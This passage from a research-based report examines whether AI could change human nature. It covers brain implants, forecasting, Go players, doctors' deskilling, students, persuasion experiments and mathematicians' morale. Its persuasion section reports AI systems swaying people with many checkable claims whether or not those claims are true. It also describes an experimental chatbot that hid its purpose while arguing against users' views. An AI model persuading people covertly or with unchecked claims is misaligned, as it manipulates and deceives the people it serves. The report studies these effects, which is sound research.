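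That makes one clear success, one partial success and one failure, which is too few to calculate a success rate. The two most dramatic predictions, about survival and the end of the human era, have not been scored. The improving record of forecasts about machines is not a reason to trust forecasts about people, because these writers have not established a similar record.

### Brain links and Vinge's easier road

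Vinge thought people would be easier to improve than machines. His figures for brain links were 100 bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) a second for stroke patients and about a million a second for a plug into the optic nerve. We can check his view by comparing today's implants with those figures.

Most modern implants carry signals out of the brain. In 2024 Neuralink, Musk's implant company, reported that its first user, a man paralysed below the shoulders, could control a cursor at 8 bits a second. A practised person with a mouse manages about 10. In 2023 a team in San Francisco decoded the attempted speech of a woman paralysed by a stroke at 78 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Readers can guess much of an English text in advance, so each character carries about one bit of new information. At six characters a word, including the space, 78 words a minute is roughly 8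 bits a second, before accounting for errors.

In 2025 the American company Paradromics reported a data rate of more than 200 bits a second from an implant in sheep. Its researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep and identified them from the animals' brain activity. The result shows that the hardware can carry that much information. But the sheep only had to listen, while a person who wants to speak or write has to choose what to send.

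The closest thing to Vinge's optic-nerve plug is PRIMA, an implant under the retina that helped people with a common form of blindness read letters again in a trial published in 2025. If each of its 378 light-sensitive pixels sent one on-or-off signal thirty times a second, the implant could transmit at most about 11,000 bits a second, or 1% of Vinge's figure. PRIMA also uses the eye's remaining nerve cells, and Vinge warned that adding a fast connection to the brain's existing paths would be vastly harder.

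All these devices restore some of what illness or injury took away, so none counts as enhancement. Over the same three decades, machines went from losing at chess to solving famous problems in mathematics. Vinge was wrong about implants. He thought the human brain had already solved the hardest problems, but engineers have to understand its solutions to build on them, and they can train an AI system without that understanding.

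Vinge's idea of amplification also covered people who simply work with computers. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and organizers did. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won such an event against grandmasters who also had computers. For a while this seemed to support his idea. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Whether the same will happen in research is uncertain, but Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are sometimes already better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

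### Forecasting slow changes over 25 years

Forecasts about human traits may need to look decades ahead, and very little research has examined how well anyone does that. One of the few studies is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2023. It used probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock chose two things that rarely change, the list of countries with nuclear weapons and the borders between states.

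Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted which countries would get nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but specialists in borders had no such advantage. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on borders than on proliferation. So expertise can improve forecasts over 25 years, but only on some subjects, and the experts' confidence is no guide to which ones.

Rare events make such results fragile. If something has a 1% chance of changing each year, the chance that it changes within 25 years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. A person who always answers "no change" will then be right 78% of the time without knowing anything about the subject, and one surprise can change who scores best. Tetlock and his colleagues tested this by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead grew in a scenario where Iran had built a nuclear bomb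 before 2022 and disappeared in one where there had been a nuclear war.

Many human traits also change slowly, so "much the same as now" is usually a good forecast for the next 25 years. Superintelligence is supposed to cause a surprising change that would make this forecast wrong. Tetlock's study gives no reason to think that specialists could predict such a change. It does suggest a way to identify people who can, which is to ask forecasters for probabilities over several time spans and trust the long-range forecasts of those whose short-range forecasts on the same subject were accurate.

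### How far people underestimate their own change

In *The End of History Illusion*, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) found a problem with forecasting what people will value in ten years by asking them. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten.

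The researchers then compared, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted with what 40-year-olds remembered about the same decade of life. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. They seemed to think that they had changed a great deal until now but would change little more. This could lead them to overpay for future experiences. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their present favourite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see, today, the band that had been their favourite ten years ago.

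The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this for personality against a separate study that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The changes it measured were close to what people in Quoidbach's study remembered and larger than what people predicted. That is good evidence for personality, but they did no similar check for values or tastes. Many of the participants in Quoidbach's study also came through the website of a French television programme, so they weren't a random sample.

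Another objection is that predicting little change can be reasonable. Suppose you are equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less. Your best single guess is that you will stay the same, although you are certain to change by a point. If thousands of people guessed this way, they would seem to underestimate how much they will change. The objection doesn't apply to the questions about whether people's favourite music, food or best friend would still be the same. People could predict a change in these without knowing its direction, and they still predicted too few changes.

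Elon's respondents, by contrast, predicted large changes by 2035. The two findings are compatible, because Elon asked about digitally connected people in general and Quoidbach asked people about themselves. Asking the same people both questions would be worthwhile, since many may expect AI to transform everyone but themselves.

The illusion matters most for forecasts of what people will agree to. Someone who says they would never have a brain implant is predicting their own future tastes, and is probably too sure that their current tastes will last.

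## Studies of how people change when machines outperform them

People tend to underestimate how much they will change, so it helps to measure them before and after a machine outperforms them. AI systems have surpassed people at the board game Go, at persuading strangers by text and in parts of mathematics. Researchers have begun to record what happens to the people who used to be best at these things, and to others who hand work over to AI.

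### Go players and debaters

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Other superhuman programs followed in 2017, and professionals began to study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. To measure the quality of each move, the researchers used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was after that move than after the best move available.

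The quality of play hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Players also became more original. The first move in a game to produce a sequence nobody has played before tends to come later as more games are recorded, but it came earlier after the superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on the researchers' scale. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

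Three results suggest that players did more than memorize the programs' moves. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. Play improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have diverged from every earlier game by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would not help.

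Every professional encountered the new programs at about the same time, so Shin and colleagues had no comparison group. After 66 nearly flat years, though, it is hard to think of another cause. They studied only professionals, and only the first 60 moves of each game.

A later experiment with debaters had a different result. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set elite competitive debaters against AI systems in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems were more persuasive, and 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 percentage point (95% confidence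 interval −0.5 to 2.5), so they may not have become more persuasive at all.

The difference probably lies in whether people could learn what made the machine better. A person who understands a Go program's good move can play it, but coaching can't teach anyone to write as fast as the debating AI, whose main advantage was speed. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

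### Doctors who search with AI

Go professionals have to play their matches without a machine, so they have a stronger reason to keep their own skill than a doctor whose AI is always switched on. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

A 2025 Polish study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction, and in 22.4% after they had become used to working with AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a signal for further research and not as a demonstrated effect, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the clinics, such as a different mix of patients.

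*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
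|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the average mostly reflects the other four. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start.

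That doesn't rule out a change. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the final rate runs from about 23% to 31%. A fall as steep as the Polish one would have taken them to about 22%, just outside that range, although the two studies counted different growths. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have come to rely on it. People are more likely to stop looking for themselves when the machine is clearly better than they are.

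Doctors may also fail to use a better machine when they have one. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, even though the model alone scored 92%.

### Students who hand over the work

Education has the largest body of experiments, but few meet a high standard of evidence. In a Stanford review published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 papers from a collection of 1,686 about AI relevant to schools. Of the 868 papers added to the collection after the previous review, 201 used a randomized trial or a comparable design, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard.

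The best-known experiment, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, involved nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. They did 17% worse in the exam that followed, which they took without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, with the hints written with teachers' help. They did 127% better in practice, and in the exam they did about as well as the students who had practised without AI.

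The harm also appears outside experiments. Walker and colleagues describe an analysis of practice problems on an American mathematics platform. It compared text problems, which students can quickly paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text problems relative to graph problems, and they then did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. Since the same students did both kinds, a general decline in effort or ability can't easily explain the difference.

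Other students learned more with AI. In two studies, American college students who used general chatbots to understand unfamiliar material did better on later tests that they took without AI. In one of these studies, students who mainly had the AI draft their essays wrote better essays with it, but lost this gain when they had to write alone. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with.

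Students can't reliably tell which of these is happening to them. In several experiments in the United States and Germany, undergraduates with AI reported a better experience or a lighter workload but learned no more than those without it. This is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks people how AI has affected their thinking, including the polls about human traits in 2035.

Walker and colleagues found that some learning gains lasted, but the follow-up tests came three days to a week later. They found no good evidence about longer periods, and most of the studies took place in universities. Students who let AI do an exercise often learn less from it, but we don't know whether years of this would leave an adult less able to think a problem through.

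### Changing people's minds

The debaters took part in a larger project of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people moved these ratings by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

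The best predictor of success was the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and whether they were true hardly mattered. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

AI can correct false beliefs by the same means. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. Their belief fell by about 12 points when the AI gave relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade them, and by 9 when they knew it would try to persuade them. It fell far less when the AI had to argue without evidence.

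Most of the persuasive effect wears off. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in a set of election experiments, about half of the effect remained after one month in Britain and a third in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI had also raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers had, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on participants' new decisions about donating.

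These participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that hid its purpose. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

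So a short argument that people attend to changes their views much more than a long campaign they barely notice. But this comparison overstates the open conversation's advantage if its effect fades as quickly as in the British experiments, where about 15% remained after several months. At that rate, the 21 points would shrink to about 3. Also, the hidden chatbot could argue only when users raised the subject, and many people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Someone who asked it about politics every day might have changed their views more.

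Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nobody has yet seen AI persuasion in real politics on the scale found in the experiments. One likely reason is that campaigns can't pay every voter to sit through a 14-minute conversation. This barrier would be lower if people consulted an AI about most of their decisions, because they would start the conversations themselves.

### Mathematicians who doubt their future

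Mathematics shows what may happen to people's sense of purpose when a machine starts to do the work they trained for. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the past couple of months. According to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, a Hindi news report on the survey, 9% had become more likely to stay, 76.5% felt less motivated to do research, and 59% were worried about whether mathematics would still be a meaningful career for them in ten years.

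The written answers are more informative than the percentages. One respondent had published several proofs that AI discovered and thought the results were nice and good for a CV, "but I am not proud of them". Another said they could probably compete with colleagues by using AI as much as possible, but might prefer to leave because they would enjoy that kind of mathematics less. This is some evidence that pride in one's own competence doesn't transfer to work a machine has done. Other respondents worried about money and expected universities to spend it on AI instead of hiring young researchers. The 69.9% would include both people who fear unemployment and people who have lost interest.

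Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through email lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem just as they were preparing to send the survey out, so respondents may have been unusually gloomy. Nearly all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further results.

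Young scientists also change their plans for other reasons. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports on another survey, of young biomedical researchers. In March 2025, a third of those who had expected an academic career no longer did. The main worry then was US government policy on research funding and foreign students. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* also points out that a change in odds does not necessarily mean a change in behaviour. Universities could find out in a few years by counting how many of these mathematicians have left.

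For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at their world congress in July 2026 and was surprised to find many of them optimistic, at least about the near future. Even those who expected AI to surpass people at every mathematical task argued that solving open problems is only one reason for doing mathematics.

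The evidence from Go covers a longer period and is mixed. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity nobody could defeat. But the other professionals whose moves Shin and colleagues studied kept playing and got better.

### What would count as a change in human nature

A change in some Go professionals or doctors affects far too few people to alter what is typical of human beings. To do that, a change would have to last and spread to most people, and some definitions of human nature also require people to inherit it. The table shows what this would mean in each case and which predictions the results are relevant to.

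| Measured change | What would have to happen | Prediction it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Go professionals play better. | Most people learn from machines and keep what they learn. | Vinge: people amplify their intelligence with computers. |
| Some doctors may detect less without AI. | People lose everyday abilities and don't recover them. | Dennett: people come to depend on AI and lose skills. |
| Students learn less when AI does the work. | Whole generations grow up without the practice. | Elon's experts: people think less deeply. |
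| AI changes people's opinions. | People become easier to persuade than before. | Kulveit and colleagues: people lose influence over institutions. |
| Mathematicians lose motivation. | People in most walks of life stop caring about achievement. | Bostrom: people without useful work find other purposes. |

The results on persuasion differ from the rest. Even if AI permanently changed everyone's opinion about a tax, human nature would stay the same. The experiments reveal a trait people probably had already: arguments with many checkable claims sway them, and they are bad at noticing which claims are false. An AI can exploit this trait without changing it. If the concern is that people will lose control of their institutions, this may be more worrying than a slow change in human nature, because it can happen now.

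Socially learned traits can become typical quickly. In 1820 only about one adult in eight could read, and today nearly nine in ten can, without any genetic change to explain the rise. A skill could disappear in the same way if schools and parents stopped teaching it. Whether this would change human nature depends on the definition. It could under Griffiths and Stotz's definition, which includes the surroundings in which children develop. Machery's definition excludes whatever comes from social learning, so losing the skill would not change human nature, because children would still be born with the capacity to learn it.

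A change that Machery would count has to come through evolution, which is slow. Breeders use a simple equation to estimate how far selection moves a trait in one generation:

R = h² × S

Here S is the difference between the parents' average and their whole generation's average, h² is the share of the variation that children inherit, and R is the resulting change in the children's average. Suppose that people who depend heavily on AI have slightly more children, so that parents are on average 0.05 standard deviations less inclined to think for themselves than their generation. If h² is 0.5, the average falls by 0.025 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation takes 40 generations, or about a thousand years. Superintelligence could change people much sooner only by another route, such as editing genes or redesigning brains, and none of these studies tested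 such a route.

These studies also all concern AI that excels at particular tasks, so people can still move to other fields. One of the young mathematicians was thinking of moving into AI safety, and another of studying something more applied. If machines surpassed people in nearly every field, changing fields would not help, and the loss of purpose might be deeper than the survey suggests. Or people might mind less, because their friends would be outdone too.

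A lasting change would most likely begin in childhood, and nobody has yet grown up with these systems. A child who was six when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is now about ten. Researchers who want to compare that child's unaided reasoning at eighteen with that of earlier generations will have to wait until 2034 and keep giving the same tests until then.
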